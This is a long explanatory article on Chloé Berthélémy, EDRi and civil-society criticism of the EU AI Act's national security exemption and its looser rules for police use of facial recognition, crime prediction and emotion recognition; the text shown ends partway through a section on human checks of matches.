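# Chloé Berthélémy and EDRi's criticism of the AI Act's exemptions for national security and police

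## Who is Chloé Berthélémy, and what did EDRi say about the AI Act?

Chloé Berthélémy is a senior policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of organisations that campaign for human rights in the digital environment. She works on policing and state surveillance in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. During the 2023 negotiations and again after the law's adoption, EDRi and its partners objected that it excludes AI systems governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, sets looser rules for the police than for most other users, and lets the police keep much of their use of AI out of public view.

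Nearly all of this criticism is joint work. Others at EDRi led its work on the Act, and Berthélémy does not seem to have published anything on the exemptions under her own name.

### Berthélémy's post and subjects

According to EDRi's *Our Team* page, Berthélémy leads the network's policy work on law enforcement, migration and data protection. This includes police cooperation, cross-border access to data, and the EU's agencies and databases. She also works on online freedom of expression, particularly under the EU's regulation on terrorist content. Before joining EDRi, she campaigned for youth rights at European level. She holds a double master's degree in European affairs from Sciences Po Lille and Aston University. Two speaker biographies also list surveillance among her subjects: CPDP's *Chloé Berthélémy*, for a conference on privacy and data protection, and CCC's *Chloé Berthélémy*, for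 a 2025 event of the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association.

Much of this work involves getting documents from institutions. The profile *Chloé Berthélémy* on AsktheEU.org, a website where anyone can request documents from EU bodies, lists about 17 requests since 2020. She asked for material on inspections of Europol (the EU's police agency), on a Commission questionnaire about encryption, and on the revision of Prüm, the arrangement under which national police forces exchange biometric and other data. Europol refused the earliest request on the list, and she received only part of what she wanted from several others.

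Berthélémy's clearest recorded position on a technology that the AI Act now covers also concerns Prüm. In September 2020 the European Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee discussed a plan to add facial images to the exchange, so that police in one country could search for a face in another country's files. According to Biometric Update's *EU police face biometrics system debated by lawmakers*, Berthélémy told the committee that policing and justice in the EU suffer from systemic racial bias, and that the likelihood of false matches was reason enough not to put the system into operation. She said this seven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so her remarks show her view of police facial recognition, not of the Act's rules on it. More recently she managed the project behind EDRi's *Shadow Evaluation Report* (2026), on the EU's data protection rules for the police.

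### The Act and its route into law

The Act grades AI systems by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights. Most systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest tier and carry no obligations, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*. Systems in the next tier, such as chatbots, must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems are legal only with testing, documentation, human oversight and, in most cases, registration in an EU database. An annex lists the areas in which a system can count as high-risk, including employment, education, migration and law enforcement. The top tier consists of practices that the Act prohibits, either outright or with exceptions. One of these is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics.

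Duties also differ between providers, which develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, which use them. A company that sells face-matching software to a police force is a provider, and the police force is a deployer. The distinction matters to EDRi's case because a system can be well tested by its maker's standards and still cause harm through the way an authority uses it.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, then each agreed on its own version. The EU reconciles such versions in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. By the summer of 2023, the two versions differed widely on policing. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces, as well as emotion recognition and predictive policing in several settings. In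 a statement carried by EUbusiness, EDRi called Parliament's position "in many ways a win for fundamental rights". The Council had added an exemption for national security and a series of exceptions for police and migration authorities.

EDRi therefore spent the second half of 2023 mostly defending Parliament's text against the Council's, though it wanted stronger protections than Parliament did, especially on migration.

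The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The member states gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, unanimously according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and the law entered into force that August. Its rules apply in stages. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but according to The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, amendments that year postponed them for law enforcement and other areas. In *EU approves delays and other amendments to certain EU AI Act obligations* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis attributes the delay to sustained pressure from industry and doubts that the EU would have its guidance ready in time.

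### Four joint statements in 2023

EDRi took a position on national security well before the trilogues. In March 2022 it endorsed the proposals in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) that covers military and national security uses. Four joint statements followed in the second half of 2023, directed at the closed trilogue talks.

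EDRi and twelve other organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, drafted the first of these statements in July 2023. Statewatch's *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* describes it as the latest in a series of civil society calls on the Act and reports more than 150 signatories. The list has 150 entries, but at least two organisations appear twice, so the actual number is slightly lower. The demands were to give people affected by AI the means to find out about it and challenge it, limit surveillance by security, police and migration authorities, and resist lobbying by large technology companies. On surveillance, the signatories asked negotiators to reject the Council's national security exemption, remove its exceptions for the police, and require public authorities to register high-risk systems publicly.

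In September the coalition returned with a statement on state uses alone. The list on Amnesty International's *EU policymakers* page has 115 numbered signatories, organisations and individuals together, many of the individuals being academics. They made three demands:

- prohibitions on uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, including biometric surveillance and predictive policing;
- public transparency and oversight when police, migration and security agencies use high-risk AI;
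- rules that properly cover these authorities, with national security inside the law's scope.

The coalition argued that the use of AI by police and security agencies needs the closest scrutiny and the clearest limits, because these agencies decide who may move freely, who faces prosecution and who may claim asylum. The signatories added that the data behind such systems reflects past discrimination, and that buying the systems gives private companies influence over core functions of government. An annex listed, article by article, which of the Council's changes the negotiators should strike out. The September text is therefore the most useful of the four for understanding what the coalition was asking for.

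The third statement had far fewer supporters and addressed only the Council. On 29 November, a week before the decisive trilogue, 16 organisations asked in EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023) for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces (identifying people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features), no arbitrary exemptions for national security, police or migration control, and full public accountability for the riskiest systems. The Council was the right institution to address, as the member states' ambassadors discussed the draft behind closed doors that same day. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (2025), the journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann obtained documents from these meetings, which show that several governments were critical of extending the prohibitions to law enforcement.

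The fourth came on 8 December, when the last trilogue was already running over time. It was an open letter to all three institutions, *Do not trade away our rights!*, from 70 civil society groups and 34 individuals, all listed in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). The individuals included Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Its tone was harsher than that of the September annex, which had proposed amendments. The letter accused member states of "extremist demands" for police powers, and again opposed blanket national security exemptions and the plan to exempt police and migration authorities from transparency rules.

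Adding these numbers together would count many groups more than once, because EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and many smaller groups signed in July, September and December. The lists show one broad and durable coalition, but not that every signatory had studied the legal point about national security.

### The deal and the promise of "no loopholes"

The final trilogue opened on 6 December. An official who took part told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators sat in a room for a day and a half and turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks. The negotiators announced a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December.

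Spain held the presidency of the Council at the time, and Carme Artigas, its secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, opened the press conference. She said that negotiators had settled every outstanding political issue and that the text contained "no loopholes" undermining fundamental rights. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement likewise promised strong safeguards against public authorities abusing technology.

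Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that had helped to draft the July statement, rejected both of Artigas' claims. In *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, it pointed out that there was no definitive legal text yet and that France intended to keep discussing the wording. It called the national security exemption a loophole that could let governments avoid the rules for any activity they labelled as national security. But Access Now also admitted that it could not judge the final wording, which was still unpublished in December 2023, so outsiders could not check Artigas' assurance or much of the criticism.

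Part of the dispute is over what "loophole" means. Artigas had a point if it means a gap that lawmakers left by accident, since the governments had fought for these exemptions and knew what they were getting. But the finished Act plainly has loopholes in the sense of ways for an authority to avoid the safeguards. Whether they undermine rights in practice is harder to answer, and critics disagree. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer who is very critical of governments' use of algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice lawful, because national and constitutional law still protects fundamental rights.

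In its first reaction, on 9 December, EDRi listed some gains, including a compulsory assessment of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights and some public transparency about where authorities and companies use such systems. It called the exemptions for police, migration and national security authorities a major loss for public oversight. Speaking for the network in EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), staff member Sarah Chander said the law would be "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs", and her colleague Ella Jakubowska called the package on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm".

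### Verdicts on the finished law

The coalition published its full assessment on 3 April 2024, once the law's text was available. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) assesses the 6 March version of the law against each of the three headings in the July 2023 statement.

The gains are more substantial than the title suggests. At first, only providers had transparency duties. The coalition says it persuaded the negotiators to include deployers, so public authorities must in principle register their use of a high-risk system and enter a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. This assessment is a written account of how the system may affect people's rights, and the coalition also claims credit for its existence. High-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements for people with disabilities. People can complain to a supervisory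 authority and, for some decisions, demand an explanation. Even the partial bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and public facial recognition were a gain, as a sign that the EU was prepared to prohibit some uses of AI.

Despite these gains, the coalition criticised the national security exemption, the exceptions within the bans, and the decision to put police and migration entries in a non-public part of the EU database. It also objected that providers can now decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, and that EU companies may still export systems that the Act bans in the EU. Its complaint about almost every gain was that the safeguard does not cover the authorities the coalition most wanted it to bind.

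When the Act entered into force in August 2024, EDRi used the phrase "modest step" in the heading of its statement. On social media, EDRi said the law had "not really" delivered the focus on people and human rights that civil society had wanted, though it acknowledged some positive aspects. It said there was still room for meaningful implementation, measures to fill the remaining gaps, and national bans on uses that the Act permits.

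That judgement has changed little. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act*, from 2025, described civil society as generally lukewarm about the law and still listed the national security exemption among its main faults, although it welcomed the Commission's guidelines for narrowing what counts as a national security use. By 2026 EDRi was also defending the Act against new amendments. In a joint paper introduced in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, EDRi and eight other organisations argued that the amendments delay safeguards, weaken transparency and open further loopholes.

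### How much of this is Berthélémy's own

An archived copy of EDRi's *Our Team* from October 2020 lists Chander as the lead on AI and Berthélémy as working on content moderation, cross-border access to data and surveillance. During the AI Act negotiations, the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi* again named Chander as the person in charge of EDRi's work on the Act. Chander said the highest priorities were bans on predictive policing and on uses of AI in migration, and Jakubowska named a ban on biometric surveillance.

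The April 2024 analysis credits eleven contributors, of whom only Jakubowska is from EDRi. It also thanks Chander, by then at the Equinox Racial Justice Institute, for leading the coalition's core group for three years. Berthélémy is not among the contributors or the individuals who signed the September and December texts. Given her field, she may well have advised colleagues on the police provisions, but none of these documents credits her with doing so.

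EDRi also publishes guest articles on its website. *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), which criticises the exemptions for national security and the police, is by Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian affiliate.

EDRi's *Chloé Berthélémy* page collects nine posts under her name, on data retention, encryption, spyware, Europol and related subjects, but none is about the AI Act. The closest is *The colonial biometric legacy at heart of new EU asylum system*, which she wrote in April 2024 with Laurence Meyer of the Digital Freedom Fund. It concerns a reform of Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, that would add facial images, include children from the age of six and ease police access. Berthélémy and Meyer argued that the EU was building a "regime of exception" for migrants within its own privacy law. They did not mention the AI Act, but the coalition made a similar charge against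 it that same month, and complained that AI systems in migration databases such as Eurodac need not comply until 2030.

A month later, Berthélémy and Viktoria Tomova, then a communications officer at EDRi, touched on AI regulation in *It's time for a heart-to-heart about the EU's surveillance agenda*, an opinion piece for Euronews. They wrote that the EU takes pride in setting global norms on data protection and AI, but that its influence on state surveillance is not always for the best. The rest of the article is about encryption and the Commission department that proposed scanning private messages for images of child abuse.

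## Why does EDRi object to excluding national security from the AI Act?

EDRi mainly objects that a government can exempt an AI system from the Act by declaring a national security purpose, and that the Act has no procedure for checking this claim. EDRi and its partners accept that national security can justify exceptions, but they object to a clause that grants them all in advance.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

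The exemption is in Article 2(3), and recital 24 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) explains it at length. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.) Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems not placed on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

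The word "exclusively" limits the exemption less than it seems to. An intelligence service can buy a product that a company developed for shops or police forces, and under recital 24 the service's own use of it for national security still falls outside the Act. The word matters more when a system also serves other purposes. A company that sells one system for both national security and policing must meet the Act's requirements. If the police use an intelligence service's system, even temporarily, they must make sure that it complies.

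The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it also covers private companies. Security agencies often need these companies because, according to Vogiatzoglou (2024) in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop AI systems without industry. The wording also makes the exemption depend on the purpose of the activity, whichever institution carries it out. A police force can therefore be exempt when it carries out a national security task, but an intelligence service cannot be exempt when it helps to solve a burglary.

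Parliament adopted its position on the 2026 amendments on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments did not change the national security paragraph, as the amended version in *Article 2 Scope* shows.

### One facial recognition system, three situations

Suppose that a company sells software that compares every face passing a railway station's cameras with a watchlist.

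If an intelligence service uses an AI system to look for members of a group it suspects of planning a bombing, the AI Act does not apply. The service needs no fundamental rights impact assessment, entry in the EU database or permission from a judge, unless national law requires them.

If a police force uses the same software to find a man wanted for armed robbery, the Act applies to both the company and the police. A live search is then lawful only under strict conditions, which normally include prior approval by a judge or an independent authority.

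In the third situation, the intelligence service and the police share the system. The company must comply with the Act because it sells the system partly for policing. The police must also comply when they run a search, but the intelligence service's searches remain exempt. The same camera could therefore be used for a search that a judge has approved and then for one the Act doesn't cover, and the only difference between them would be their stated purpose.

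Recital 24 does not cover a fourth possibility, in which the intelligence service runs the search and gives the police a name. Police who receive only the result are probably not deployers, because they do not use the system under their own authority. Data protection law would then have to provide most of the safeguards.

### How the exemption got into the Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only military systems. According to ECNL, the Council added national security in a compromise text under the Slovenian presidency, in the second half of that year. Earlier in 2021, the member states had already put almost the same wording into their version of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality of communications. Vogiatzoglou describes that as their response to losing a case in the EU Court of Justice in 2020 over phone and internet records.

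France then became the exemption's most forceful defender. On 18 November 2022 its representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. The exclusion was already in the draft, so France did not introduce it. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December, as European Sources Online records. At a later meeting Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France's position.

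Parliament gave way in the final negotiations. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," an anonymous source on its side told Maggiore and colleagues. A lawyer working for Parliament's conservative EPP group shared the campaigners' objection, telling the journalists anonymously that Article 2(3) violated fundamental rights, European law and every constitution. The French government did not reply to the journalists' questions.

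### EDRi's argument, step by step

The coalition makes the argument most fully in its April 2024 analysis, published by Amnesty International among others. It begins with the fact that the exemption is automatic. Normally, an authority that wants to depart from a law must explain why. Article 2(3) instead limits the scope of the Act, so a government that uses AI for national security has nothing to justify under it.

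EDRi argues that, under the exclusion, a government could introduce biometric mass surveillance without assessing its effect on fundamental rights or showing that the system meets high technical standards and does not discriminate against certain groups. The Act's prohibitions would not apply either. ECNL warned in 2022 that governments could bring back banned systems by reserving them for national security.

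Vogiatzoglou sees the exclusion as a smaller loss, because the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and transparency are very basic and already contain many exceptions for the police. This is a reasonable point about the technical standards, but a weaker one about the prohibitions and the impact assessment, which are among the few parts of the Act that make an authority consider whether it should use a system at all.

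The coalition also argues that the EU treaties do not justify such a broad exemption, and that the EU Court's rulings require governments to justify exceptions case by case, in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Finally, the coalition sees no clear national procedures for checking whether a threat is real, whether it is serious enough to justify using an AI system, and whether the authorities respect fundamental rights when they use it.

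Hungarian immigration law, though unrelated to AI, shows what can happen without such a check. The security agencies can declare a foreigner a threat, and their opinion binds the immigration authority. According to Matevžič's *Bukla (C-26/25)* (2026), neither the foreigner nor the authority learns the reasons. Judges may read the secret file, but that does not help the foreigner answer it. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has fought this system in court for years, and presents the Bukla case as the latest ruling to reinforce the right to know.

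ECNL often cites the abuse of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO developed it for national security, but governments also used it for ordinary law enforcement and to spy on ministers, journalists and dissidents. Recital 24 partly addresses this concern, because the Act would apply to such a tool if police used it. But the recital offers little protection when a government spies on journalists and calls that national security.

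### Does EU law forbid the exemption?

Governments defend the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act also cites this article, and adds that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

The EU Court rejected a similar argument in October 2020. In *Privacy International*, the UK and other governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications could not apply to national security laws, because the work of intelligence agencies is an essential state function. According to National Law Review's *CJEU Restricts Indiscriminate Access to Electronic Communications*, the Court ruled that EU law does not stop applying merely because a national measure serves national security.

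The Court ruled the same way in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about rules that make telecoms companies store their customers' data. According to PILA's *CJEU rules mass surveillance by member states must respect privacy* (2020), such rules must respect the Charter and the principle of proportionality, under which they may go no further than their purpose requires. Vogiatzoglou identifies the part of the ruling that matters most for the AI Act, which limits the national security exception to things the state does entirely by itself. Once a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, because it covers public and private bodies alike.

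Later cases support the same view. In March 2026 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion on Estonia's restrictions on Huawei equipment in mobile networks. According to MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, Ćapeta cited the Court's 2024 judgment in *Protectus* and concluded that Article 4(2) does not remove national security measures from EU law. Under the opinion, authorities must give reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk, even if a court needs special methods to examine secret information. The opinion does not bind the judges, who were beginning their deliberations when the Court announced it.

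These cases largely refute the claim that the treaty *obliged* the EU to exclude national security completely, a point Danes je nov dan also makes. It is much less clear that the treaty *forbade* the EU to exclude it. In the telecoms cases, an EU law already covered the companies, and governments wanted national security measures to be exempt from it. With the AI Act, lawmakers were setting the scope of a new law, and they are usually free to regulate less than the treaties allow.

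Vogiatzoglou leans towards EDRi's view, arguing that the Court's rulings are part of the EU's primary law and therefore override the Act, but writes only that the exemption "arguably" conflicts with them. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) leaves open whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI. Prabu and Wisniak both work for ECNL, so they have no reason to play down the case against the exemption. The coalition's statement that the exemption "goes against established jurisprudence" is more confident than the law supports, at least until somebody brings a case.

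Victory in court might also bring less than EDRi hopes. In *SpaceNet*, a later case on data retention, the Court accepted that a state facing a genuine threat, present or foreseeable, may have everyone's communications data stored for a limited period. Tzanou and Karyda, in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, ask in their subtitle whether the 2020 rulings were one step forward and two steps back. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* welcomes the extension of EU law into this area, but finds it problematic that the Court's test depends entirely on the involvement of private companies. An agency that built its own AI and used only its own data could still fall outside EU law.

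### Where does national security end?

The exemption worries EDRi more because there is no agreed definition of national security, and the Act does not provide one. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. But EU law defines public security, which the Act does cover, in very similar terms. Vogiatzoglou quotes a 2018 regulation that refers to a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, including the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population.

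The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the nature and seriousness of the threat. A threat to national security must be grave, specific, and either present or foreseeable. Public security covers the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime. A company cannot apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because it does not know what threats its customers will face, though a judge could perhaps apply it to a particular operation afterwards. ECNL made the same complaint in 2022, arguing that a developer cannot tell a system for investigating organised drug crime from one for investigating a bomb threat.

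Terrorism is the hardest case because the police investigate it as a crime and the Court gives it as an example of a threat to national security. Prabu and Wisniak therefore fear that governments will try to justify any counter-terrorism programme under the exemption.

Maggiore and colleagues go too far when they write that the authorities could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance if the police have national security concerns. Keeping order at a demonstration is normally a matter of public security, which recital 24 puts under the Act. A government that called an ordinary climate march a threat to national security would be misusing the exemption, but the Act does not require it to prove the threat to anyone before it starts the surveillance.

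Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the damage. Suppliers want to sell to both the police and intelligence services, so a separate system that ignores the Act may not be worth developing. The exemption might then be more of a "power play" than something governments use. This is plausible for suppliers' duties, but commercial pressure does not make users meet theirs. An intelligence service that buys a compliant product can still use it without an impact assessment, and for purposes that the Act otherwise prohibits.

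### Which protections remain?

AI systems excluded from the AI Act are still subject to human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and does not exclude national security. It lets a state restrict privacy for national security if the state can show that the restriction is necessary, which is much how EDRi wants the AI Act to work. The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also binds every member state.

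EU data protection law also applies more often than its wording suggests. The General Data Protection Regulation and the Law Enforcement Directive, its counterpart for the police, both exclude national security. According to Vogiatzoglou, the Court's rulings limit that exclusion to purely governmental activity. If an intelligence service feeds its AI data that an internet provider or a police force collected, data protection law and the Charter still apply.

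National courts can help as well. In 2017, Spain introduced an algorithm called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. When the campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused, citing national security. Prabu and Wisniak report that the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered access. The case supports both sides, because the government stretched national security to cover electricity subsidies and a court stopped it, but only seven years after Civio's request.

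Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, worries about the delay. Van Brakel told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight mostly begins after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain or trust that anyone will listen. The AI Act was supposed to add checks before an authority uses a system, and the older laws only partly replace these.

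Prabu and Wisniak looked for signs of abuse across Europe and found many uses of AI in security work. France has used algorithms since 2015 to search communications metadata for possible terrorists, and in 2024 it authorised another to detect foreign interference. But they describe no case in which a government relied on Article 2(3) to avoid the Act. Spain and Serbia made their national security claims about systems introduced before the Act, and Serbia is not a member state. Hungary had not invoked the exemption for its use of facial recognition on protesters. Governments classify much of this work, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody uses the exemption.

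### A similar exemption in the Council of Europe's convention

The coalition also accuses the EU of setting a bad example. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, adopted a convention on AI in 2024, which also has a broad national security exemption. The EU's choice probably did not cause this. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* says negotiators for both texts were considering the same exclusion at the same time, and EU governments took part in both negotiations.

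The convention does differ in that its exemption comes with a reminder that states must still respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its explanatory report lists the European Convention on Human Rights among their obligations. The reminder creates no new duties, but it makes the exemption harder to read as permission to ignore existing ones.

### What national governments could do

If national security is the member states' responsibility, nothing prevents them from regulating their own agencies' use of AI. In November 2025 Danes je nov dan asked the Slovenian government to do so, with four proposals:

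- a protocol that narrowly defines the use of AI for national security and separates it from criminal investigation;
- stricter rules for AI in policing and migration, especially for remote biometric identification;
- a clear procedure for authorising facial recognition on recorded footage, including what happens after a refusal;
- a public register of all AI systems in the public sector, national security included, with internal monitoring and immediate suspension if a system violates fundamental rights.

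The protocol addresses EDRi's complaint most directly, since it would give courts and supervisors a standard for checking a government's claim. The register is harder to defend in full, because a public entry for every intelligence system could show a hostile state what Slovenia can and cannot detect. A confidential register open to an independent supervisor would avoid that risk and still let someone outside the agency check the claim.

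Prabu and Wisniak also recommend that campaigners take governments that misuse the exemption to court and ask judges to apply the conditions from the telecoms cases to AI. Those conditions are prior approval by a judge, a time limit, and proof that the threat is genuine and at least foreseeable.

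## Which limits on AI are loosened for the police?

The AI Act applies to the police outside national security work, but some of its bans still allow certain police uses, and some duties on high-risk systems have exceptions mainly for police and migration authorities. EDRi and its partners objected to most of these. For live facial recognition, however, the Act restricts the police more than it restricts a supermarket.

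### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments are known as the "digital omnibus" on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones most duties for high-risk systems in policing and similar areas to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers' stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The main dates for the police are now:

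| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the limits on live facial recognition | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for new systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk duties for older AI in the EU's large migration and police databases | 31 December 2030 |

In its April 2024 analysis, the coalition said the bans could apply as early as November 2024, but they took effect in February 2025. The omnibus did not change the bans' exceptions for police.

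Under recital 39 of the omnibus, whether a system counts as "older" depends on when the first unit of its type and model went on the market. A police force could therefore buy a copy in 2029 of a product first sold in 2027, and the high-risk duties would not apply to it until August 2030 unless the design had changed significantly. Private companies are treated more leniently, since their unchanged systems can stay outside those duties indefinitely. Still, the delay means that much of the dispute over police safeguards concerns rules that many systems will not have to meet for years.

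### Live facial recognition

The Act bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, except for three purposes. According to the adopted text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these are:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
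- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours, but if the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything. The police can use the system only if their country has passed its own law allowing it, and that law may set stricter rules.

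The ban covers only law enforcement, so a supermarket that scans its customers' faces has to follow data protection law and, in time, the high-risk duties, but not the ban. The coalition's September 2023 annex, published by Amnesty International, had demanded a ban on live and retrospective identification in all publicly accessible spaces, including border areas, "by all actors, without exception". According to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, Parliament had supported a full ban on live use that June. It gave this up in the December deal.

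In April 2024 the coalition objected that the Act prepares the way for legalising some of these uses for the first time in the EU. This is a fair political prediction, though the Act itself does not authorise any police force to do anything. Governments can use it as a template, and a minister who does so can tell parliament that the EU has already approved the idea.

### Searching recorded footage

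The Act treats facial recognition on recordings as high-risk rather than banning it, and adds some conditions for the police, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, the police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not run untargeted searches, with no link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a specific missing person. They also may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally.

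But the police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop's camera records a burglar, for example, they can run the face through a database to get a name, which is probably the most familiar use of the technology. They need approval once they have a suspect and want to find that person in other footage.

The coalition called these safeguards easy to circumvent. It also complained that suspicion of any crime could be enough for a search, a lower threshold than under existing data protection law. The adopted wording does accept a link to any criminal offence, however minor, but the older threshold still applies. Article 26 expressly preserves the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows the police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The danger is that police forces will treat the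 AI Act's conditions as the only ones they must meet.

### Hungary's Pride law

Hungary shows how important the distinction is between live and recorded footage. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing the police to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Budapest Pride went ahead that June with a record crowd. In July the police announced that they would not penalise those who had taken part, so there were no fines against participants in the march for a court to examine.

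Prabu and Wisniak found that Hungary has not claimed the national security exemption for identifying marchers, so the ordinary police rules apply. The police would break the Act if they identified marchers live, because attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes and is punishable by a fine rather than the required four-year sentence. Waiting a few minutes would not make this legal, since the Act's definition of live identification includes short delays.

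If the police filmed the march and searched the recordings a week later, the ban would not apply. The conditions in Article 26 do not start until December 2027, or August 2030 for older systems. Once they apply, Hungary would have to explain how a petty offence counts as the "criminal offence" that Article 26 requires. Until then, marchers would have to rely on data protection and human rights law.

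This supports the coalition's argument that lawmakers were wrong to think the extra time makes retrospective searches less harmful. Someone deciding whether to join a march has as much to fear from a fine that arrives the next month as from an officer who recognises them on the day.

### Crime prediction, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The ban on crime prediction is narrow. Nobody, including the police, may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests *solely* on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when objective and verifiable facts already link the person to it. Predictions about places, such as maps of where burglaries are likely, usually fall outside the ban because they do not assess individuals. In September 2023 the coalition had asked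 for a ban on every predictive and profiling system in policing and criminal justice, including those that target groups and locations.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety reasons. A police force therefore may not normally use AI to infer how its own officers feel at work, but it may use the same software on a suspect in an interview, subject to the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The coalition wanted a complete ban, and Parliament's text would have extended the prohibition to law enforcement. The final rule is hard to defend. If the technology is too unreliable or too intrusive for an employer to use on staff, it is not obvious why police should be allowed to use it in an interview, where the person has less freedom to leave and more to lose.

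The adopted ban on biometric categorisation applies to everyone. It forbids sorting individuals by their biometric data to work out their race, their political, religious or philosophical views, their trade union membership, their sex life or their sexual orientation. The coalition's analysis incorrectly describes the practice as prohibited in the workplace and education but still allowed for police and migration authorities.

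The ban still has a clumsily worded exception that mentions the police. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, that could free the police from the ban altogether. Recital 30 suggests a narrower meaning, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which might help to find someone who matches a witness's description in a photo archive. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so only the courts can settle which reading is right.

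### Lighter duties for high-risk systems

#### Two people to check a match

Facial recognition can pick out the wrong person, so the Act normally forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, this requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In September 2023 the coalition asked negotiators to reject the exception.

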